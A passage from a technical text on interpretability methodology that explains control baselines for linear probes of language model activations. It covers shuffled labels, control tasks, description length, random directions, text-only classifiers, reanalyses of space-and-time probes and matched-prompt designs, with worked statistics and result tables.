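The added ones count the real labelling as one of the possible shuffles, so p can never be zero. Jalal-Kamali used 200 shuffles per layer. From layer 16 onwards, accuracy on the real labels was higher than on any shuffle, which gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

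An experimenter who tests many layers needs more shuffles. Yen's strictest analysis compared the probe with 100 shuffled-label probes at each of 21 layers and used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. The smallest possible p-value was 1/101, and 21 times that is 0.21, so no result could have been significant. Reaching 0.05 would have required at least 419 shuffles per layer.

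For a balanced test set of 478 independent sentences, the standard deviation of chance accuracy is √(0.25/478), or 2.3 percentage points. About 95% of shuffled runs should therefore score between 45.5% and 54.5%. The standard deviation of chance AUROC is about 0.026.

Choosing the best layer is one of several things that can widen the actual spread. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes for correctness in medical question answering, using four models and four styles of wording. With shuffled labels, the mean AUROC over all layers was 0.488, but the best-layer values ran from 0.497 to 0.622. The best-layer values are the fairer comparison for the study's scores on real labels, 0.71 to 0.77, because those also came from selected layers. The scores on real labels are still higher, but by a smaller margin than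 when compared with the mean.

Small test sets have a similar effect. Mendi and Bent trained a probe to tell which of five kinds of gap in a conversation an assistant might fill, such as a factual error or an undefined term. They had about 40 examples of each kind and tested on 30% of them. Chance is 0.20, but probes with shuffled labels reached about 0.29. With some 60 test examples, the standard deviation of chance accuracy is around five percentage points, so the best of several layers could easily reach 0.29 by luck. The real probe scored 0.506 before the model began to reason. At the end it scored 0.335, which is well above chance but not far above the shuffled-label result.

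The spread also depends on which labels the experimenter shuffles. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels and tests on the real ones. If true and false activations form two well-separated clusters, the direction of a probe fitted to random labels will still point partly toward one cluster or the other. The probe may then classify most test examples correctly or most of them wrongly. Its accuracy still averages about 50% over many shuffles, but may be far from that in a single run. Shuffling the test labels as well removes this source of spread.

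### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe trained on shuffled labels scores at chance on new examples however much it has memorised, because the memorised labels don't help it predict new ones. This control is therefore a poor measure of the probe's capacity. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces random labels that a probe can memorise in training and apply to new examples.

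They studied ELMo, an earlier language model built from recurrent layers, and trained probes to label each word's part of speech with one of 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word in both the training and test text, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

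| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes do almost equally well on the real task, but the large network does nearly as well on arbitrary tags, so memorised words could account for much more of its 97.3%. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a network with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real labels and 93.0 on the random ones. Dropout, a popular form of regularisation that randomly blanks out inputs during training, did not reliably help. Smaller hidden layers and the right weight penalty did, as did fewer training examples for parts of speech.

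Even the linear probe scored 71.2 on the control task. Linear probes can memorise less than networks can, but they can still memorise a lot when the same words appear in both training and testing. A similar control for a world state would give each file or city a random label and test whether the probe can recover that label from new sentences about the same file or city.

### Shuffling within groups

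Mehrafarin and Konstas took the activation at each token of a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and copied it into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Across 25 tasks, a linear probe predicted these labels on held-out questions with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe might score well just by detecting a token's position in the chain.

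They therefore trained two control probes. The first used a random label for each position in the chain, the same for every question in a task. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words. The second used the real labels, shuffled among activations at the same position, so that each position kept its success rate but the labels no longer corresponded to particular questions.

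| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC | Qwen 2.5 7B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Random, fixed for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real, shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The middle row shows that the probes can read position to some extent. The last row is more directly relevant because it shows that position could contribute very little to the real score. The controls exposed one failure, on a task about causal judgements, where the Qwen probe's AUROC was 0.524, slightly below its score on the fixed random labels.

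*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a related method for networks that track a changing state through a sequence. It swaps whole series of labels between sequences, so each series stays intact and each position keeps its usual mix of labels. On a bracket-matching task, control probes trained on the swapped labels averaged between 0.2415 and 0.2432, almost exactly the 0.2423 obtainable from position alone, while probes trained on the real labels reached 1.000.

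The random labels in these designs keep different information, so they test for different things:

| How the experimenter randomises | What the control probe can still use |
|---|---|
| One random label per word | The identity of words seen in training |
| Shuffle across all rows | Nothing that carries over to new examples |
| Shuffle within groups or positions | How common each label is in each group or position |

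Shuffling labels within positions does not rule out other shortcuts. For instance, some questions may be easier than others, and a probe that could detect easy questions would score well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones.

### Objections to selectivity

Hewitt and Liang intended control-task accuracy to measure only the probe, reasoning that a model cannot have encoded tags drawn at random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption by running the same control on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They found that accuracy also depended on the model. A linear probe scored 48.75% on the trained model and 35.76% on the random copy, and a small network scored 69.58% and 45.71%. The control task requires the probe to recognise words, which is easier with the trained model's activations.

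Selectivity can therefore be misleading in comparisons between layers or models. In Hewitt and Liang's results, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than the second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity may be easier to read in the first layer. If so, the lower selectivity would be weak evidence of how well that layer encodes parts of speech. Comparing two probes on the same activations is safer because the representation is fixed.

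*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In its setup, Alice knows the labels and Bob has only the activations. The *description length* is the smallest number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels.

In the version that is easier to run, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is now the number of classes. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so good predictions are cheap and confident mistakes are expensive. With blocks ending at examples t₁, t₂, … , t_S, the total is

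L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. Since the probe must predict each block before training on it, memorising earlier labels is no help unless they say something about later ones. Sending 1,116 coin-flip labels takes at least 1,116 bits on average, even though a 4,096-dimensional probe could fit all of them afterwards.

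Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a network of two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Description length in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe settings at that layer, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. Description length also ranked layers 1 and 2 consistently, whereas their order by accuracy could change with the random seed.

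Description length is thus a better measure of how readily a probe can extract a label, but a confound can also make it short. If prompt format predicts the label, a probe needs only a few examples to learn that rule.

### Random directions

Some probes are trained without labels, so the experimenter has no training labels to shuffle. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced one such method, contrast-consistent search. It pairs each question with the answer "yes" and then with "no", and looks for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities that add up to one, with one of them close to zero. This condition doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Researchers therefore reverse the predictions if accuracy is below 50%, so the reported score is always at least 50%.

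A baseline of 50% is too low for such a probe. Suppose the true statements lie near (1, 0) and the false ones near (−1, 0). Almost any random direction would separate them, but half of these directions would have the labels reversed. The average accuracy of random directions would therefore be 50%, but it would be close to 100% after flipping the reversed ones. The effect is weaker in activations with thousands of coordinates, but a few directions often account for much of their variation, and a random direction can pick up some of it. A better baseline is the accuracy of many random directions, scored with the same reversal rule as the probe.

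Random directions are also useful for checking a probe trained on one dataset and applied to another, like Yen's. The test of restored against copied years had 108 claims with restored years and 62 with copied years. If the scores and labels had been unrelated, about 95% of AUROCs would have fallen between 0.41 and 0.59. At layer 28, however, the middle 95% of 1,000 random directions ran from 0.09 to 0.91. A permutation test on the labels, allowing for the choice among 21 layers, gave p = 0.0005, the lowest value possible with 2,000 shuffles. The permutation test showed that the claims were easy to separate, but a direction with no connection to the NQ-Swap training data could often separate them too.

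When Yen drew the random directions evenly in all dimensions, the probe's AUROC of 0.98 at layer 28 was significantly higher than theirs after correction (p = 0.02). When Yen drew them to match how the claim activations vary, p rose to 0.15 and no layer was significant. The evidence for transfer therefore depends on how the random directions are drawn, and neither method is obviously right.

### What shuffled labels cannot detect

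Shuffling the labels breaks their link to everything in the prompts, including format. If most multiple-choice prompts are labeled "true", a probe that reads only whether a prompt is multiple-choice scores well on the real labels. It falls to chance on the shuffled ones, because multiple-choice prompts are then no more likely than others to be labeled "true". A probe that reads the actual state would give the same two results, so this control can't show whether a probe reads state or format.

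Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, gives an example of a classifier that passes the shuffled-label control without using any model's activations. The data were 400 prompts that researchers use to study whether models recognise when they are being tested. The test prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the others were real requests from users. The classifier used only which words occurred in each prompt. Its AUROC was 0.993 on the real labels and averaged 0.515 on shuffled labels.

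The medical study nevertheless concludes from its shuffled labels that its probe reads correctness, "not spurious structure in the hidden states". The drop to near chance does not support this, because a probe that relied on spurious structure would also have dropped. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* describes the control more accurately, as a test of whether performance depends on the match between labels and activations and not just on label balance or the fitting procedure. It uses a separate control for wording. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for test questions that a model saw in training, also requires both randomised labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences.

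Jalal-Kamali's results show how much the two kinds of control can differ. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model beat its shuffled labels at every layer tested from layer 4 onwards, and its balanced accuracy peaked at 0.866. But a probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not produced the responses, reached 0.72 with the same labels. Some prompts were more ambiguous than others, and either model's activations could reflect that.

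Shuffling labels within each format can expose a format confound, much as Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled them within each position. The shuffle preserves the link between format and label, so the control score shows how accurate the probe could be using format alone. If all multiple-choice prompts are true and all others false, shuffling within formats changes no labels, so the control probe scores exactly as well as the real one and selectivity is zero. This works only for formats the experimenter has recorded. The shuffle would still break the link between the labels and an unnoticed difference in punctuation, so the control score would not reveal that confound.

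## Comparing the probe with classifiers that see only the text

An experimenter can measure how much of a probe's score could come from the wording of the prompts by training a *text-only baseline*, a classifier that gets the same labels and the prompt's words but none of the model's activations. Shuffling the labels doesn't measure this. If the baseline predicts the labels as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has computed anything beyond what can be predicted from the words.

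### Building the baselines

The usual baselines range from very weak to fairly strong. The last two in the table also use parts of the model or its architecture.

| Baseline | What the classifier receives | What a clear gain over it excludes as the whole explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Nothing, since it always gives the most common label | Unequal numbers of each label |
| Length | The number of characters or words | Longer prompts under one label |
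| Word counts | How often each word occurs | Single words that go with a label |
| Averaged static embeddings | The mean of fixed word vectors learned from other text | The general associations of those words, as far as an average captures them |
| Input embeddings | The mean of the model's own token vectors before the first layer | What the model's vocabulary holds before any processing |
| Random network | Activations from the same architecture with random or permuted weights | Mixing of the input that needs no training |

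Each baseline needs the same training and test examples as the probe. It should also see all the text available at the probed token. If the probe reads the last token of a long conversation, a classifier that sees only the final message is too weak a baseline.

Word counts usually come with a weighting called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its basic form, a word that occurs c times in a prompt, and in n of the N training prompts, gets the value

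c × ln(N/n)

A word found in every prompt scores 0, while a word that occurs twice in a prompt and is found in only 10 of 1,000 prompts scores 2 × ln(100), or about 9.2. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes for unsafe requests, tries four inputs: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and length alone. The character sequences, which can capture stems and word endings, did best, so the paper uses them as its baseline.

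A word-count classifier can use only the words that appear in its training prompts. If those prompts include "scared" but not "frightened", it can't use "frightened" to classify a new prompt. Static word embeddings address this by giving related words similar vectors. Methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe learn one fixed vector for each word from the words that appear near it in billions of words of text. The experimenter averages the vectors of each prompt's words and trains a linear classifier on the averages. Averaging discards word order, and "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit".

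The model's own input embeddings can also serve as a text-only baseline if the experimenter averages them over all tokens. No probe can beat chance on the embedding of a final full stop alone, so using that as the baseline would make almost any later layer look good.

A random network has learned nothing, but it still mixes information from different tokens. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trains sentiment probes on BERT, an early transformer, and on randomly reinitialised copies. It argues that a comparison with random guessing does not distinguish structure the model computed from structure already in the input. In a test of spatial information, the trained layers improved only slightly on the random network, but the difference reached Z ≈ 25 by the final layers. Z measures a difference relative to the spread of the baseline's scores, so a small improvement can have a very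 large Z if the random copies score alike.

What the experimenter randomises also matters. A copy that keeps the trained embeddings also keeps their word associations, and is usually harder to beat than a fully random one. Permuting the trained weights within each matrix preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement.

### The gain over the strongest baseline

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, scores each probe by its margin over the best of several text baselines:

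gain = probe accuracy − accuracy of the strongest baseline

The choice of baseline can change how a result looks. In *From Encoding to Generation* (October 2026), Bollepally, Yamauchi and West trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to tell which of ten emotions went with a short description of a situation, such as a ball breaking someone's window. They had 400 descriptions for each emotion and kept 20% for testing.

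| Classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe with shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on input embeddings | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Probe at layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe beats the shuffled-label baseline by 53.0 percentage points and TF-IDF by 9.0. Word counts alone therefore account for 44 of the 53 points, and the probe's gain over TF-IDF amounts to 72 of the 800 test descriptions. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Bollepally and colleagues also chose the layer using only the training data. They list no baseline built from separately trained static embeddings, and such a baseline might have come closer to the probe.

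The average hides large differences between emotions. In separate tests on pairs, the probe distinguished "devastated" from "sad" with 75.5% accuracy, against 66.7% for TF-IDF. For "afraid" and "terrified", the probe's accuracy was 60.3%, slightly below TF-IDF's 61.4%.

Kazei tested a probe that predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, would answer a factual question correctly. On 296 questions about events before the model's training cutoff, the probe was 84.8% accurate, 32 points better than always guessing the majority class. But a classifier given the question's topic, its intended difficulty and features of its text reached 81.8%, only 3.0 points below the probe. On the 153 obscure questions, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate than the classifier. Kazei also warns that the probe's score is the best of 29 layers, while the classifier's is the best of only four scores,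 so the probe would tend to come out slightly ahead even if the activations added nothing.

Classifiers that see only the text can outperform probes. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), probes on six families of models distinguished German chat messages written by students from ones written by AI. When the scores are converted to AUROC, the median probe reached about 0.83, compared with 0.85 for input embeddings and 0.89 for word counts. With shuffled labels the probes fell to 0.50, so they would have passed that control easily.

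### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

Text baselines matter most when a probe result supports a large claim. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether language models learn just "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something closer to a model of the world. They ran names of places, people and events through Llama-2 models and took the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict coordinates or dates from these activations.

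Accuracy makes no sense for a continuous label such as latitude, so they report

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. Perfect predictions give 1, always predicting the mean gives 0, and anything worse than that is negative. The table gives R² on held-out names, at 60% of the model's depth.

| Dataset | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
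|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Small neural networks used as probes did little better than linear probes. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time linearly, and they called these representations basic ingredients of a world model.

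They also raised a serious objection to their own result. A model might encode only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could then learn each country's average latitude from the labels, so the map would be in the probe instead of the model.

To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and measured proximity error. For each place, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random predictions give 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.071 when the country was included in the training data and 0.164 when it was left out. When they left out whole centuries of historical figures, the error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. The probe tended to place an unseen country correctly relative to other countries but in the wrong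 absolute position. They considered this weak evidence for a representation of location itself, since a model with directions for larger regions could produce a similar result.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) had already found static embeddings hard to beat on this task in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, where they predicted the coordinates of 3,527 cities. With linear probes, Word2Vec cut the average error by 50% compared with shuffled coordinates, BERT-large by 56% and GPT-2 by 36%. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed the limited results to the small size of those language models, but they did not test static embeddings on their own, much larger datasets.

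### The same names as averaged word vectors

Barenholtz (2026) made that comparison in *World Properties without World Models*, first posted in March and later revised. He used the worldwide places and the historical figures, kept Gurnee and Tegmark's split between training and test names, and fitted the same kind of regression to averaged static vectors. He also reran Llama-2-7B and closely reproduced the published scores. The last row of the table shows a predictor that is given the true country or century and predicts the average value for the training names in it.

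| Input to the regression | R², latitude | R², longitude | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, input embeddings, averaged | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| True country or century only | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

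The last token of a name alone, often just a fragment of a word, predicts coordinates with an R² of about 0.5, so about half the variance is available before any network has processed the name. Probes on Llama's later layers do much better, and averaging its input embeddings over the whole name doesn't make up the difference.

The word associations behind the static scores need not be explicitly geographic. Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble those of places further east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "learnt", and western ones to words tied to American universities and cities, such as "purdue" and "ucla". A regression can combine many such weak clues into a rough estimate of longitude.

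An averaged vector is the same for every Washington County. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, so places or people that share a name have separate vectors. The next table covers only the names that have such a vector. The within-country correlation compares predicted with true latitude after subtracting each country's mean from both, so predicting from the country alone would give 0.

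| Input to the regression | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | Within-country correlation, latitude | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec entities | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 0.80 | 109 years |
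| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 | 0.82 | 84 years |

On coordinates, the entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, as Barenholtz says, but only in R². Their median error is twice as large. R² is computed from squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can offset many accurate predictions. Pythia's predictions are typically much closer to the correct location, but it probably makes more very large errors. On year of death, the entity vectors are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B in R², although Llama's median error is lower.

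The same method reproduced much of the evidence for representations of feelings. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported a direction in 25 language models that separated sentences about pain from control sentences, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 1.00. Averaged static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, so vocabulary may explain more of the separation than a keyword classifier's 0.73 had suggested. The static vectors were much worse than the language models at telling pain from intense positive experiences.

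Barenholtz also classified stories about twelve emotions, written by a language model told never to name the emotion. Classification with averaged vectors was correct for 41–51% of the test stories, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. The stories could still use the other words that usually appear with the emotion's name.

### Position within a country or century

In these datasets, 96–97% of the variance in coordinates lies between countries, and 99.6% of the variance in year of death lies between centuries. A high R² is therefore compatible with the country-by-country encoding that worried Gurnee and Tegmark. Barenholtz replaced each of Llama's predictions with the average prediction for that place's country. This removed all ordering within countries, yet R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93.

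None of the representations meaningfully ordered people within a century. For the names with entity vectors, the correlations were at most 0.14. Llama's probe had a median error of 84 years, so it often predicted the wrong century.

Within countries, the evidence is more favourable to Llama than the table suggests. A regression trained on every place mainly fits differences between countries. When Barenholtz removed everything that a country label could linearly predict from the activations and trained a new probe on the rest, the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. They were still 0.46 and 0.39 after he also removed what static vectors could linearly predict. The activations therefore hold some information about position within countries that cannot be linearly predicted from the country label or GloVe-style associations. Measuring the size of Llama's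 advantage would require the same refit for the static vectors.

Barenholtz also held out each of five continents in turn. Every representation then did worse than predicting the mean.

| Input to the regression | R² with continents held out, latitude / longitude | R² with periods held out, year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 / −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entities | −0.03 / −0.68 | −0.27 |
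| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 / −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 / −0.64 | 0.19 |

These results count against the idea that a probe simply reads off latitude and longitude. But leaving out a whole continent is a demanding test. Without the Americas, the probe has to extrapolate to longitudes far outside most of its training data, and it would fail if the model arranged places sensibly on its own scale but that scale didn't continue in a straight line. By contrast, Gurnee and Tegmark's held-out countries mostly had neighbours in the training data. For the historical figures, three of the five held-out periods also lay between other periods, and on those three the two language models kept a small advantage over all the static vectors.

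### Whether the comparison is fair

Llama-2-7B gives the regression 4,096 dimensions and the static embeddings give it only 300, but this difference has little effect on the fit. When Barenholtz reduced Llama's activations to the 300 directions in which they varied most, R² fell only to 0.86 and 0.87 for coordinates and 0.76 for year of death.

GloVe was trained on 6 billion tokens and Llama-2 on about 2 trillion, so some of Llama-2's advantage could come from having more text about obscure towns in its training data. The comparison cannot separate this from the benefit of processing a name in context.

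The entity vectors have a different advantage, because someone has already matched each name to the right article. A language model must identify the place or person from the name alone. Wikipedia2Vec was also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names, and partly on the links between its articles. Since a town's article normally links to its country's, the vector can pick up the country almost directly from those links. Barenholtz therefore treats these vectors as proof that fixed associations can suffice once the identity is known, and does not claim that they compete with a transformer on equal terms.

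The names with entity vectors were also easier for every representation tested. Llama's R² was about 0.90 for places with an entity vector and 0.70 for places without one.

### Probes that clearly beat the text

Kazei tested how well probes predict whether a model's answer will be correct on PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of widely varying fame, after balancing the number of correct and incorrect answers. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the strongest text baseline by 24.9 points, while the probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat it by 4.4. For a larger Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, the gain was 5.8 points, so size doesn't explain the difference. When Kazei applied Llama's probes to other question sets without retraining, they kept about 81% of their margin over always guessing the majority class.

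Wording alone is unlikely to explain a gain this large, but the model's familiarity with the subject could well explain it. A model is more likely to be right about famous people, and its activations may reflect how familiar a name is. A word-count classifier can't learn who is famous from a few hundred training questions. Adding the number of visits to each subject's Wikipedia page to the classifier's inputs would make it a stronger baseline.

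Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a probe to detect eight kinds of step in models' written mathematical reasoning, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's average AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.849 for the better of two word-count classifiers and 0.718 for a classifier that used only a passage's position in the reasoning. The probe still scored 0.919 on passages containing words typical of a different kind of step.

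That last test is a good addition to a text baseline because it uses passages with misleading vocabulary. It would be stronger if it included the word-count classifier's score on the same passages, since many of them presumably also contain words typical of the correct step. The activations can encode both vocabulary and position, so a baseline given both would be a fairer comparison than one given either alone.

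### What to infer from the gain

A gain near zero doesn't show that the model lacks the state. When the baseline is strong, decodability on those prompts can't show whether the model represents the state. If every prompt states that a file is locked or open, word counts will predict the label perfectly and leave no room for a gain, whether or not the model keeps track of the file. Static vectors and a language model can also contain the same information. When Barenholtz appended the static vectors to Llama's activations, R² rose by at most 0.01, so the activations already contained nearly all the useful information in the static vectors.

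Even a clear gain over a text-only classifier doesn't establish that the model represents the state of the world. A language model learns how a word's associations change with context, which an average of fixed word vectors can't capture. Barenholtz accepts that Llama's advantage could reflect this richer knowledge of words or something more like a map, and that his comparisons can't fully distinguish the two.

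Even when a text-only baseline scores at chance, the probe may be detecting only how closely the words are associated. In the balanced cities data, a linear classifier on word counts would score at chance because it can only add one weight for the city and one for the country. The probe's near-perfect score would be almost 50 points higher. But "Paris" and "France" have similar static vectors, so a classifier that measured the similarity between the two would probably do well too.

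Barenholtz suggests testing cases in which the described place or date conflicts with what the names suggest. Another way to separate a state from its vocabulary is to change only the word order. "The red file is locked and the blue file is open" contains the same words as "The red file is open and the blue file is locked", so a classifier that uses only word counts or averaged word embeddings must give both sentences the same score. A classifier that counts adjacent word pairs could still tell them apart, because only the first sentence contains "locked and".

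## Using matched prompts to separate the state from the prompt format

The two sentences about the red and blue files are *matched prompts*, which differ in the state and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Matched prompts remove the predictive wording before anyone trains a probe. To keep prompt format from predicting the label, an experimenter can use one format throughout or a *crossed design*, in which every state appears in every format.

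### Format and state in two coordinates

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. A locked file shifts the first by +1 and an open file shifts it by −1. Multiple-choice format shifts the second by +3 and plain prose shifts it by −3. Each coordinate also has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

If every locked-file prompt is multiple-choice and every open-file prompt is prose, the activations centre on (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The best linear probe then has the direction w = (1, 3). The noise in w·h has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²) = √10, so on new prompts of the same kind its accuracy is

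Φ((1×1 + 3×3)/√10) = Φ(3.16) = 99.9%

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the formats are then reversed, the locked-file activations centre on (1, −3), and accuracy drops to

Φ((1×1 − 3×3)/√10) = Φ(−2.53) = 0.6%

When the prompts for each state are split evenly between the two formats, the second coordinate gives no information about the label. The best linear probe is then w = (1, 0), with an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%, in either format. Training on a single format gives the same direction.

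| Training data | Best direction | Accuracy, same kind of data | Accuracy, format reversed | Accuracy, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format always matches state | (1, 3) | 99.9% | 0.6% | 50% |
| Every state in every format | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 50% |
| One format only | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 50% |

An experimenter who looked only at held-out accuracy and the shuffled-label control would prefer the first probe, even though it mostly detects the prompt format. Using a single format is the easier fix, but unlike a crossed design, it can't show whether a real model encodes the state in the same direction in other formats.

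A few training prompts where format and state disagree may not be enough to separate the two. If format matches state in 90% of the training prompts, the class averages are (1, 2.4) and (−1, −2.4). A difference-of-means probe is then right on 99.9% of the prompts where the two match, but on only 0.9% of the rest.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, found a similar problem in real activations. Klein trained one set of probes to predict whether a restaurant review praised the service, using reviews in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time, then tested them with human-written edits that changed only the opinion of the food. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, among probes with AUROCs within 0.01 of the best, these edits moved the service score by 46% to 89% of the average score gap between good and bad service. When the training data were balanced, the range was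 2% to 28%.

Selecting the training data can also create a confound. Words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative product reviews. But when Klein selected training reviews in which these words were associated with one sentiment, adding or removing the words changed the sentiment score.

Klein also shows that AUROC can miss this dependence on format even on crossed test data. Suppose T is 1 for a locked file and 0 for an open one, N is 1 for multiple-choice and 0 for prose, and the probe's score is T + N/2. Locked files score 1 or 1.5 and open files score 0 or 0.5, so the AUROC is 1 even though format changes every score. A useful measure to report is therefore how far the average score moves when the format changes and the state does not.

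### Building the prompts

Experiments usually start with a *minimal pair*, two prompts that differ by one small edit, such as swapping "locked" and "open" in the sentence about the two files. An experimenter could put both versions into three layouts, each followed by the same question about the red file.

| Layout | Red locked, blue open | Red open, blue locked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | locked | open |
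| Options: A locked, B open | A | B |
| Options: A open, B locked | B | A |

Neither the layout nor the letter of the correct answer predicts the state. Mentioning the blue file first in half the prompts also stops the phrase "locked and" from predicting it. The sequence "red file is locked" still predicts the state, because these prompts describe it explicitly.

**The edit itself may reveal the label.** In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B the premises of an argument and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Each false conclusion differed from a true one by a single edit. The model answered "YES" all 1,200 times, but a probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.96 for argument structures absent from the probe's training data.

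When they removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.82. Most of the edits reversed a statement's polarity, and a negated conclusion can look wrong without any premises. For edits that swapped the roles of two things but kept the same words, the probe scored only 0.59 without premises, compared with 0.92 with them. This subset is much better evidence that the model had related the conclusion to the premises.

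Their second task removes all cues from the candidate. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the candidate gives the ant's final position. Every false position is the true end of another path with the same number of moves, so a probe given only the candidate scores exactly 0.500. With the paths included, the probe scored 0.70 on paths of two or three moves and 0.58 on paths of four to six.

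Even the 0.70 may not mean that the model had worked out the position, because a probe could detect crude mismatches, such as a path that only goes left paired with a position to the right of the start. Using false positions from paths with the same directions but different distances would test for this.

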